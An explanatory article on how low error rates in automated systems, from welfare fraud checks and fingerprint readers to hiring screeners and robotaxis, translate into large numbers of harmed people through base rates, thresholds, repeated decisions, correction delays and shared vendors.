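# How small error rates become mass harm when AI is used on whole populations

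## What is an error rate, and what is it a rate of?

Population-scale deployment means using one automated system to make decisions about millions of people or answer their questions. Governments use such systems to check identities and to look for benefit payments that may be wrong. Companies use them to take down posts, close accounts and answer questions through chatbots. Some are machine-learning models, which derive their behaviour from examples. Others apply fixed rules written by people, or compare two databases and list the records that disagree. Any of them can be right more than 99% of the time and still make tens of thousands of mistakes, because it handles so many cases. The mistakes often fall on a few groups of people, which an average error rate does not show.

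Operators and vendors usually describe these mistakes with an error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by some total and given as a percentage. That total may be all of the system's decisions, only its decisions about honest people, or only its alarms. For the same system on the same day, the resulting percentages can differ more than tenfold.

### One table, four measures

A hypothetical welfare office pays a monthly benefit to 1,000 people, of whom 950 are entitled to it and 50 are not, perhaps because they have since found work. The office runs an automated check that flags people who seem not to be entitled. (A flag is any output that marks a person, payment or post for action.) An auditor then establishes whether each of the 1,000 is entitled and counts the check's correct and incorrect results.

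| | Check flags the person | Check does not flag the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not entitled | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Entitled | 19 (false positives) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person or thing that the system flagged but should not have, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not. Statisticians count these errors, along with the correct decisions, in a contingency table or confusion matrix. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that every measure of how well a system classifies people is calculated from this table. Four of those measures matter most here.

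| Measure | Meaning in this example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (40 + 931) ÷ 1,000 | 97.1% |
| False positive rate | Share of entitled people whom the check flags | 19 ÷ 950 | 2.0% |
| False negative rate | Share of people not entitled whom the check misses | 10 ÷ 50 | 20.0% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 40 ÷ 59 | 67.8% |

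Each line divides by a different number, so a check can be 97% accurate even though about a third of its flags are wrong. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has what the check is meant to detect (5% here).

The same measures have other names. Sensitivity, the medical term for what computer scientists call recall, is 100% minus the false negative rate, so 80% here. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 98%. Positive predictive value is another name for precision. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish sensitivity and specificity, which start from the truth about a person, from precision, which starts from the flag. Nobody knows the truth when the system makes its decision, so a caseworker has only the flag and needs the precision to know how far to trust it. An entitled claimant who is worried about next month's check needs the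 false positive rate.

Accuracy is the measure outsiders hear most often, and the least informative of the four. A check that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate on these 1,000 people, since 950 of them are entitled. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a similar example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the messages reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through. The ICO calls overall accuracy "not a particularly useful measure".

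Even specialists mix up the denominators. Weather forecasters use "false alarm ratio" for the share of alarms that turn out wrong, and "false alarm rate" for the share of uneventful occasions on which an alarm sounds anyway. For the benefit check, the ratio would be 19 ÷ 59, or 32%, and the rate 19 ÷ 950, or 2%. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction notice for an earlier paper that used the wrong term. It also surveyed articles published in the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found 26 that used the terms, 10 of them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The same term can also have more than one definition. The Japan Meteorological Agency, in JMA (2023), defines the false alarm ratio as false alarms divided by all alarms, but adds that in some cases the divisor is the total number of events. With that divisor, the benefit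 check's ratio would be 1.9% instead of 32%.

The table also assumes an auditor who knows the truth about everybody, and few offices have one. If staff investigate only the people the check flags, they can count its false positives but must estimate how many cases it missed. Some tasks have no agreed truth. The ICO gives the example of judging whether a social media post is offensive, where a system may score as highly accurate when it has only reproduced the average opinion of the people who labelled the test posts.

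### The threshold

Many systems of this sort produce a score, which is then turned into a yes or no. Suppose the benefit check scores each person's claim from 0 to 100 by how doubtful it looks. The office chooses a threshold, and the check flags any claim that scores above it. The figures so far came from a threshold of 70. The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Entitled people flagged | People not entitled but missed | Accuracy |
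|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 of 950 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 90.2% |
| 70 | 19 of 950 (2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 97.1% |
| 90 | 2 of 950 (0.2%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 97.3% |

One error shrinks as the other grows because the two groups' scores overlap. Some entitled people have untidy records and score high, and some people who are not entitled have tidy records and score low. Wherever the office draws the line, a few people fall on the wrong side, and moving the line changes who they are. To reduce both errors, the office would need better data or a better scoring method. Accuracy is a poor guide to where to draw the line because it hardly changes between 70 and 90, even though at 90 the check wrongly flags 17 fewer people and misses half of those it was meant to find.

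Where the threshold should sit depends on how bad each error is, which can't be determined from statistics. Van Calster and colleagues show how to make this judgement explicit when the score is an estimated probability. Acting at a threshold *t* implies that the harm of a false positive, divided by the benefit of a correct flag, equals *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). A surgeon who operates whenever the estimated chance of cancer reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and so treats the benefit of operating on a real cancer as nine times the harm of a needless operation. An office that stopped payments at the same 10% would be accepting up to nine wrongful stops for each rightful one, which few people would defend. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common habit of choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats the two as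 equally important, which they write is almost never true in medicine.

Because the two errors trade off, a reader needs both rates at the same threshold. A vendor of the invented check could advertise a false positive rate of 0.2% and a false negative rate of 6%. Both figures are in the table, but at different thresholds. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) argued in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that testers of face recognition should give both error rates at one fixed threshold, because that is how most installed systems run. They found that most reports on differences between demographic groups dealt only with false negatives.

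### Verification and identification

Biometric systems use faces, fingerprints or irises to verify or identify people. Verification checks a person against the record of whoever they claim to be. Identification searches many records to see whether a person is among them. In both cases, the software computes a similarity score for two samples and declares a match if the score clears a set threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two samples from the same person, and a false positive is a match between samples from different people.

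A woman collecting subsidised rice at a shop with a fingerprint reader may be turned away, even though she is who she says she is, because years of manual work have worn her fingertips and her match score is too low. This is a false negative, the error in verification that hurts the honest user. A false positive would let somebody else collect in her name, which is mainly a security problem for the programme, though she also loses out if her ration is gone. Grother and colleagues describe false negatives in verification as an inconvenience that a second attempt usually fixes. That is fair for unlocking a phone, but people need a more reliable remedy when food or money depends on the match. Dunstone (2021), in *A Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems*, a guide for the World Bank, calls for another way of proving identity so that a failed match does not shut people out of basic services.

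A camera at a railway station might be used to search every passer-by against a list of wanted people. Almost nobody who walks past is on the list. A false negative occurs when the system misses someone who is on it, and a false positive when it flags someone who is not. Grother and colleagues warn that in uses such as surveillance or visa fraud detection, a false positive could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

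The rule of thumb has exceptions, because the consequences of an error depend on how the software is used. An office door that opens for any face matching a member of staff uses identification, but the person it hurts is the employee it fails to recognise. Police investigators sometimes set no threshold and have the software return, say, the 50 most similar faces for every search. A search for someone who is not in the database then always returns wrong candidates, so the false positive rate is 100%, and the outcome depends on how well the human reviewer rejects them.

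The meaning of "positive" also depends on the system. In the welfare office it meant a flag for doubtful entitlement, so an entitled person who lost her payment was a false positive. At the rice shop it meant a match, so the woman who went home without food was a false negative. Both suffered an exclusion error, the refusal of a benefit or service to someone entitled to it. A low false positive rate makes the welfare claimant less likely to lose her payment, but it has no bearing on whether the woman at the shop gets her rice.

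### Decisions, people and people harmed

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) is an international standard for what biometric testers should count. It defines the false reject rate as the share of verification transactions with a true claim of identity that the system rejects, and the false accept rate as the share with a false claim that the system accepts. For identification, the false-negative rate covers only searches for enrolled people, and the false-positive rate only searches for people who are not enrolled. All of these are rates per transaction, and one transaction may contain several attempts. If the woman at the shop presses her finger to the reader three times and the third press works, two of her attempts have failed but the transaction has succeeded.

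None of these is a count of people. Suppose the welfare office runs its check every month for a year on the same 1,000 claimants, with the threshold at 70. It wrongly flags 19 entitled people a month, or 228 wrong flags over the year. If the cause lies in a person's own record, such as a misspelt surname, the same 19 people may receive all 228, twelve each. If the mistakes fall at random each month, an entitled person's chance of never being wrongly flagged is 0.98 to the power of 12, about 78%, and roughly 205 different people will receive at least one wrong flag. The error rate per decision is 2% in both cases, but the share of entitled people wrongly flagged at least once during the year is 2% in the first case and about 22% in the second.

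Match error rates leave out people the system could not enrol. If a fingerprint system could not record a man's prints, it cannot mismatch him, so he is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Dunstone points out that stricter image-quality requirements at registration increase the number of people who fail to enrol and also improve the match error rates. A programme can therefore publish a better error rate by turning more people away.

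The number of people harmed can be smaller or larger than the number of people the system got wrong. A caseworker might review one month's 19 wrong flags and clear 12 before payday, so that seven claimants lose a payment. If those seven support eleven partners and children between them, the lost payments harm 18 people.

### Errors and harms

The size of the harm varies as much as the number of people affected. If the woman at the shop wipes her finger and the second reading works, she loses a minute. But if the fingerprint reader keeps failing and the shopkeeper has no other way to confirm who she is, she loses a month's rice. A tester who logged only her first attempt would record the same false negative in both cases.

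Medicine has long distinguished errors from the harm they cause. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) publishes an index that grades medication errors by their effect on the patient. The lowest category covers situations that could cause an error but have not. The next categories cover errors that never reached the patient, followed by errors that reached the patient without doing harm. The highest categories distinguish temporary harm, permanent harm, harm that required life-saving treatment, and death. A hospital that reported only its number of errors would count a wrong pill that a nurse caught at the bedside the same as an overdose that killed someone.

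AI has no vocabulary this settled, although the OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes one that starts with the same distinction. An AI incident is an event in which a system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. By these definitions, a wrong flag that a caseworker clears before payday is at most a hazard. The OECD also lists ways harms differ, including severity, the number of people affected, whether the damage is reversible and whether it may happen again. Fear of the next letter from the welfare office is harder to count than lost money, so a tally of harm will usually leave it out.

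A single percentage leaves out which mistakes an office makes and how much harm they do. Two more invented offices, Northgate and Southgate, each check 1,000 claimants, of whom 50 are not entitled to their payments. Each office makes ten mistakes, so both are 99% accurate. Northgate's mistakes all let people keep payments they should have lost, while Southgate's all stop payments to people who are entitled to them. How many people Southgate hurts, and how badly, also depends on how often it runs the check, whether the same ten people are affected each time, how many others live on each payment, and how long the office takes to correct a mistake.

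## How does a small rate turn into a large number of harmed people?

Southgate, the invented office that wrongly stops ten payments among its 1,000 claimants, could correct those mistakes in an afternoon. A national agency with the same error rate and 10 million claimants would wrongly stop 100,000 payments every time it ran its check. Statisticians call this figure the expected count, which is the number of people the system decides about multiplied by the chance of a mistake about each one.

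If the errors are independent of one another, the actual number will be very close to the expected one. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is the square root of *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *N* is the number of people and *p* is the error rate. For the national agency this is about 315, so nearly every run would produce between 99,000 and 101,000 wrongful stops. The agency can predict roughly how many people will be affected, though not which ones. A more accurate system may not make up for the larger number of people. With a tenth of Southgate's error rate, the national agency would still wrongly stop 10,000 payments.

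### The same people each month, or different people

Most of these systems make decisions about the same people repeatedly. Suppose a million households each collect a food ration once a month, and a fingerprint reader fails to recognise 2% of honest collectors each time. If those collectors have no other way to prove who they are, 20,000 households miss their ration each month, which adds up to 240,000 rations over a year.

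As with the welfare office's monthly flags, who goes without depends on the cause of the failures. If 2% of households fail each month and the failures are independent from month to month, 21.5% fail at least once in the year. A persistent error recurs for the same person because its cause, such as worn fingertips, lies in that person's data, body or circumstances. If all the failures are persistent, the same 2% of households fail every month.

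| Over one year | Independent failures | Persistent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Households that lose no ration | 784,700 | 980,000 |
| Households that lose one | 192,200 | 0 |
| Households that lose two | 21,600 | 0 |
| Households that lose three or more | 1,500 | 20,000 (each loses all twelve) |
| Rations withheld | 240,000 | 240,000 |

The average failure rate is 2% a month in both cases, but the harm is very different. Most families can get through one month without a ration by borrowing from neighbours, while 20,000 families who never receive one are outside the programme altogether. Independent failures do more damage, however, when a single missed payment is enough to get a tenant evicted, because they reach more than ten times as many people.

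Real systems probably produce a mixture of persistent and independent failures. Suppose 10,000 households fail every month, and the other 990,000 each have a 1% chance of failing. The monthly rate is still almost exactly 2%, and about 122,000 different households lose at least one ration during the year. An operator can tell which situation it is in by checking what share of the households that failed this month fail again next month. That share would be 2% if the failures were independent, 100% if they were all persistent, and about half in this mixture. The check requires records that link each failure to a household, which a monthly average does not need.

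### How long each mistake lasts

The number of people in trouble at any moment also depends on how quickly somebody corrects the mistakes. Under Little's law, the average number of people in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. The operations researcher John Little published a proof of the law in 1961. It holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, regardless of the order in which staff deal with people.

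The number of people wrongly cut off at any moment equals the number of new errors per day times the days it takes to correct one. An agency that wrongly cuts off 100 people a day and restores them after three days has 300 people without payments at any time. If correction takes 90 days, it has 9,000. If an agency halves its error rate but its appeals take twice as long, the number stays the same. Some benefit agencies have taken years to reverse wrongful decisions.

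The average correction time can be much shorter than the wait most people in the queue face. Suppose the agency corrects 90 of each day's 100 mistakes in ten days, but the other ten take 400 days because the records are complicated. The average is 49 days, so 4,900 people are waiting at any moment, and 4,000 of them have complicated cases. The agency could truthfully announce that it fixes nine out of ten mistakes within ten days, even though about four in five of the people now waiting face a delay of more than a year. If five of each day's 100 people never complain or give up, their mistakes are never corrected, and the number of people wrongly cut off keeps growing by 1,825 a year.

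### Who can absorb a mistake

Losing a payment for three weeks may harm one person much more than another. Someone with savings loses an evening to phone calls, while someone without savings may miss the rent, pay a late fee and borrow at a high interest rate, and will still owe that debt after the agency has apologised and paid the missing money.

Suppose 100,000 of a million claimants have no savings, and a wrongful stop costs each of them $1,000 but costs a claimant with savings only $50. If 20,000 mistakes fall evenly, 2,000 of them affect people without savings, and the total cost is $2.9 million. But suppose people without savings move house and change jobs more often, so their records contain more mismatches and they receive 8,000 of the 20,000 mistakes. The total cost then rises to $8.6 million, even though the error rate is the same. Estimating the total from the average error rate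 and the average cost of an error works only if a person's risk of an error is unrelated to what it would cost them, and poverty can easily raise both.

### Faults that strike everywhere at once

Whether mistakes are independent doesn't affect the expected number of them, but it does affect how much the number varies. If a system serves 10 million people and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly refused each month, about 10,000 people will be wrongly refused every month, and the operator can hire enough staff to help them. A second system serves the same number of people and works perfectly, except for a one in 1,000 chance each month of a fault that refuses everybody. It also averages 10,000 wrongful refusals a month, but its operator would probably see none for decades and then face 10 million at once.

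Shared faults also make each mistake take longer to correct. Suppose the agency that wrongly cuts off 100 people a day has enough staff to restore 150. If a faulty software update cuts off another 20,000 people one night, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 50 a day and need 400 days to clear it. Averaged over ten years, the update adds only five or six mistakes a day to the usual 100, so it would barely change the long-run error rate.

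### One vendor, many institutions

A fault can also spread across institutions that buy the same product. Suppose a million people each apply to three banks for an account, and every bank wrongly refuses 2% of them. If the banks' mistakes are independent, about 59,000 people are refused by at least one bank, but only eight by all three. If the banks all use one vendor's model with the same data and threshold, the same 20,000 people are refused by all three. The banks make 60,000 wrongful refusals in both cases.

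Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. The same people then tend to fare badly everywhere, which is called outcome homogenisation. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that shutting people out across a whole sector is wrong even when they belong to no recognised group. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which Creel wrote with Rishi Bommasani and others, gave the first mathematical definition of outcome homogenisation, in terms of people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues (2023) looked for such people in data from commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found some users whom every available system misclassified.

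*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of decisions in actual use. It covers 4.2 million job applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and a machine-learning model for the position scored their play. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no human considered them further. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. If every rejection were an independent draw at the average rate, the share would be about 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline allowed for some positions being harder to get than others, and the observed share still exceeded it for every number of applications. Part of the reason may be that pymetrics stored each applicant's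 results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications to several employers.

A rejection is not always a mistake, and some people may be poor candidates for every job they try. To examine this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant passed at least 52 of them. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs, however, and in a simulation with a more realistic choice of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

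The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The rejections there closely matched what would be expected if each firm decided independently, which the researchers take as a sign that the clustering at pymetrics may come from having a single vendor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. That removed the differences in merit that would make some real people's rejections cluster no matter who screened them.

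Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the main reply to the critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes the next person on the list, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. A shared ranking also may not leave out the same people year after year, since a person's position can change with new qualifications or experience. Hedden and Raghavan also think discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes come from one algorithm.

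Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, sharing an algorithm would leave more people without any job. They regard this as unrealistic for hiring, because it assumes that more jobs exist when firms use different algorithms. But many other decisions do work this way. Banks do not have a fixed number of current accounts, and when a fingerprint reader fails to recognise a woman at a ration shop, nobody else becomes entitled to her rice. Their argument is therefore strong for jobs but much weaker for benefits, bank accounts and identity checks.

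Monoculture might also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking of candidates or a shared, more accurate one. In some cases each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two firms hire weaker candidates on average than if both had used their own rankings. Two independent rankings contain more information than one, and the firms lose some of it when they share a ranking.

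Raghavan's later paper with Hedden qualifies this result. In their simulations, an algorithm that averaged many firms' estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately, although they doubt it would be practical to build. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on the losses in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". But overall welfare is a sum over everybody, so it can be high even when a few people bear most of the loss. Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. A shared system that stops showing someone to recruiters after a few unlucky results collects no further evidence about that person, so the mistake may never be detected.

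### People make mistakes too

This doesn't show that automated systems do more harm than the people they replace. Caseworkers, recruiters and drivers also make mistakes, and their errors can be correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people who speak with a non-native accent, so an applicant may meet the same prejudice at every firm. Across a whole population, even a small improvement in accuracy can spare thousands of people from harm.

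Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence for this objection. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 such crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 or so expected with human drivers. The company calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator and publishes the data for others to check. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

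Yet on November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

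It was the second such pause of the year. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that on May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had driven between the cones closing off freeway lanes under construction. Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. Its recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

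Waymo's cars can have a good average safety record and still share a fault. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have not driven enough freeway miles for a reliable one. It also counts crashes, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total. The next car to meet the same cones is likely to make the same mistake, since it runs much the same software. An earlier fault, in which cars moved off before a stopped school bus had withdrawn its stop sign, was present in the software releases from August 20, 2025 until a new release on November 5, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the road safety regulator. Shared software also has an advantage, because no authority can retrain every human driver in a state overnight, but one update can repair every Waymo car and one decision can take them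 all off the freeway.

### When the human baseline is the right comparison

Comparing a system with people makes sense when the system takes over work that people would otherwise do, on the same cases, and the comparison counts the same harm for both. Waymo's street figures come close to meeting these conditions. The company uses human crash rates from the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and counts injuries to anyone in the crash, whether or not they were in its car. Its comparison estimates how the number of injury crashes changes when its cars replace the present mix of drivers.

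That mix includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a city that could make human driving safer in other ways might want a stricter standard. Waymo cites a study that used one, based on insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment. The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

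Comparing averages also leaves out who is harmed. A system could halve the total number of wrongful refusals but wrongly refuse the same group of people every month, whereas the old caseworkers had spread their mistakes across different people. That group would be worse off than before, and other people's gains would not make up for this unless someone arranged compensation.

Many automated checks also do work that people never did at the same scale. Suppose an agency's caseworkers used to review 10,000 claims a year and wrongly stopped payments on 5% of them, affecting 500 people. The agency replaces them with an automated check that reviews all one million claims and wrongly stops 1%. The error rate is now a fifth of what it was, but 10,000 people a year lose money they are entitled to. If the agency compared only the error rates, it would see an improvement and miss the 9,500 additional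 wrongful stops. The check may also find many more payments that ought to stop, and the agency should weigh that benefit against the additional wrongful stops.

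## Why can most flags be wrong when a system is nearly always right?

An agency must know how many wrongful and rightful stops its check produces before it can weigh one against the other. Suppose a national agency checks 10 million claims, of which 0.5% are ineligible. The check flags 90% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 1% of the eligible ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
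|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Eligible | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 144,500 | 9,855,500 | 10,000,000 |

The check classifies 9,895,500 claims correctly, an accuracy of 99%. Yet only 45,000 of its 144,500 flags are correct, a precision of 31%, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags are entitled to their money. Eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the eligible claims produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the ineligible ones.

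Most people's intuition fails on this kind of problem. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has, and a blood test that never misses it but gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people at random would produce, on average, one true positive and about ten false ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. The base rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a result by the quality of the test and forgetting how rare the disease is.

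### From counts to a formula

Bayes' theorem expresses the same counting as a general rule. The chance that a flagged claim is ineligible equals the chance that a claim is both ineligible and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged at all. Flagged claims are either ineligible ones that the check caught or eligible ones that it got wrong, so the divisor is the sum of those two chances. If *b* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity (the share of ineligible claims the check catches) and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

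precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For the agency, *b* × *s* is 0.005 × 0.9, or 0.0045, and (1 − *b*) × *f* is 0.995 × 0.01, or 0.00995. Dividing 0.0045 by the sum of the two gives 31%, the share of flags that are right. Multiplying 0.0045 and 0.00995 by 10 million gives the 45,000 right flags and 99,500 wrong ones.

Another version of the theorem gives the number of right flags for each wrong one:

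right flags per wrong flag = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × (*s* ÷ *f*)

The fraction *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) depends only on the population, and *s* ÷ *f* depends only on the check. Here they are 1 ÷ 199 and 90, so the odds that a flagged claim is ineligible are their product, 0.45. A flag from this check is strong evidence, since it makes those odds 90 times higher than they were before the flag. But it raises the probability only from 0.5% to 31%, which justifies reviewing a claim but is a poor reason to stop paying it.

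### The base rate or the false positive rate?

The next table keeps the 10 million claims and the 90% sensitivity, and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 450,000 | 95,000 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 45,000 | 99,500 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 45,000 | 199,000 | 18% |
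| 0.5% | 0.1% | 45,000 | 9,950 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% |

The base rate and the false positive rate affect precision about equally. If the thing sought becomes ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall tenfold to keep precision at 31%. Many searches are for things much rarer than ineligible claims, such as illegal images in private messages. Better detection does little for precision, since catching every ineligible claim would raise it only to 33%. The number of people wrongly flagged depends far more on the false positive rate than on the base rate. If the false positive rate stays the same, that number hardly changes when the base rate falls from 5% to 0.05%.

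An agency can make a larger share of its flags correct by checking only the claims that are more likely to be ineligible. Suppose it has good reason to think that half of the ineligible claims are among the 1 million with a recent change of circumstances. Checking only those would produce 22,500 right flags and 9,750 wrong ones, a precision of 70%. The agency would find half as many ineligible claims as before, with about a tenth of the wrong flags. As Scientific American points out, doctors do something similar when they order a test because a patient has symptoms. The disease is more common among people with those symptoms, so a positive result is more likely to be correct.

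Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure measured on one population may be badly wrong for another. If a vendor tested the agency's check on 1,000 ineligible and 1,000 eligible claims, it would record 900 right flags and 10 wrong ones, and could truthfully advertise 99% precision. Precision can also fall because a check has worked. If the agency stopped all 45,000 ineligible payments it had found and no new ones appeared, the base rate in the next run would be 0.05%. At the same error rates, about 96% of the flags would then be wrong.

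An early example comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. Even if software detected every break-in, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, which sounds low, the site's only security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

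He also worried that the officer would stop responding to alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection, so he was extrapolating. If he was right, low precision also leads the officer to miss some of the real intrusions that the system detects.

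### Looking for anything suspicious

Axelsson compared two ways of finding intruders. Signature detection looks for traces of known attacks, and anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine. In the few test results he could find, the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were far above what his imagined site could tolerate, while the best signature detectors came close to meeting that limit. But the signature detectors missed many attacks of new kinds.

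A search for anything unusual produces more false alarms than a search for one specific problem, because an innocent person has more ways to set it off. Suppose the agency's original check looks for one mismatch, such as wages that an employer reported and the claimant did not, and 1% of eligible claims show it for innocent reasons. The agency then starts flagging any claim with at least one of 20 mismatches, each found in 1% of eligible claims and independent of the others. It now flags 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of eligible claims. That is 1.8 million wrong flags, and precision is below 3% even if the new check finds every ineligible claim.

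*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that even requiring many matches before raising an alert can fail badly at preventing false alerts. Its hypothetical system monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made, and compares them with lists of suspicious activity. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one attribute, and the system raises an alert after 15 matches.

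If investigators named the 15 attributes in advance, an innocent person's chance of matching all of them would be about 3 in 10³⁵, so no such person would ever turn up. But the system accepts any 15 matches, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches five attributes on average, and the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. That gives each innocent person a 0.0226% chance of matching 15 or more, which would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system caught them all, about 4% of its alerts would be right.

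Collecting more data produces more false flags unless the operator also raises the threshold and accepts more missed targets. With 2,000 attributes instead of 1,000, an innocent person would match 10 of them on average, and about 83,500 people in the same city would match at least 15.

False alerts also fall mostly on the people the system holds the most data about. In Pollanen's example, a system checks 100 attributes of each person in two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people and issues an alert when at least three match. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one. The expected numbers of false alerts are about 1,400 and 32,300, so a fourfold difference in the chance of a match produces a 23-fold difference in false alerts. Raising the threshold to six matches would reduce the numbers to about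 one and 1,700, but almost all the people still wrongly flagged would live in the heavily watched neighbourhood.

Pollanen's model treats attributes as independent, but real ones are linked. Someone who works near a crime scene will match on the location, the nearby shops and the bus route together. He argues that such links make high match counts more common, so a real system with these settings would raise more false alerts than his formula predicts. The model provides little information about how well such a system would find real targets, which an agency would also need to know before rejecting the idea.

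### What a second check can do

Most agencies would reply that a person reviews each flag before the agency acts on it. Suppose reviewers clear 80% of the wrong flags in the 10-million-claim example and keep 95% of the right ones. That leaves 19,900 wrong flags and 42,750 right ones, so precision rises from 31% to 68%. The reviewers don't need to be as accurate as the automated check, because 31% of the claims they review are ineligible, compared with 0.5% of all claims. But the agency now misses 7,250 ineligible claims instead of 5,000.

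Another equally good review would raise precision to 91%, but only if the new reviewers made their mistakes independently of the earlier reviewers. If both teams misread the same kind of file in the same way, the extra review would add little.

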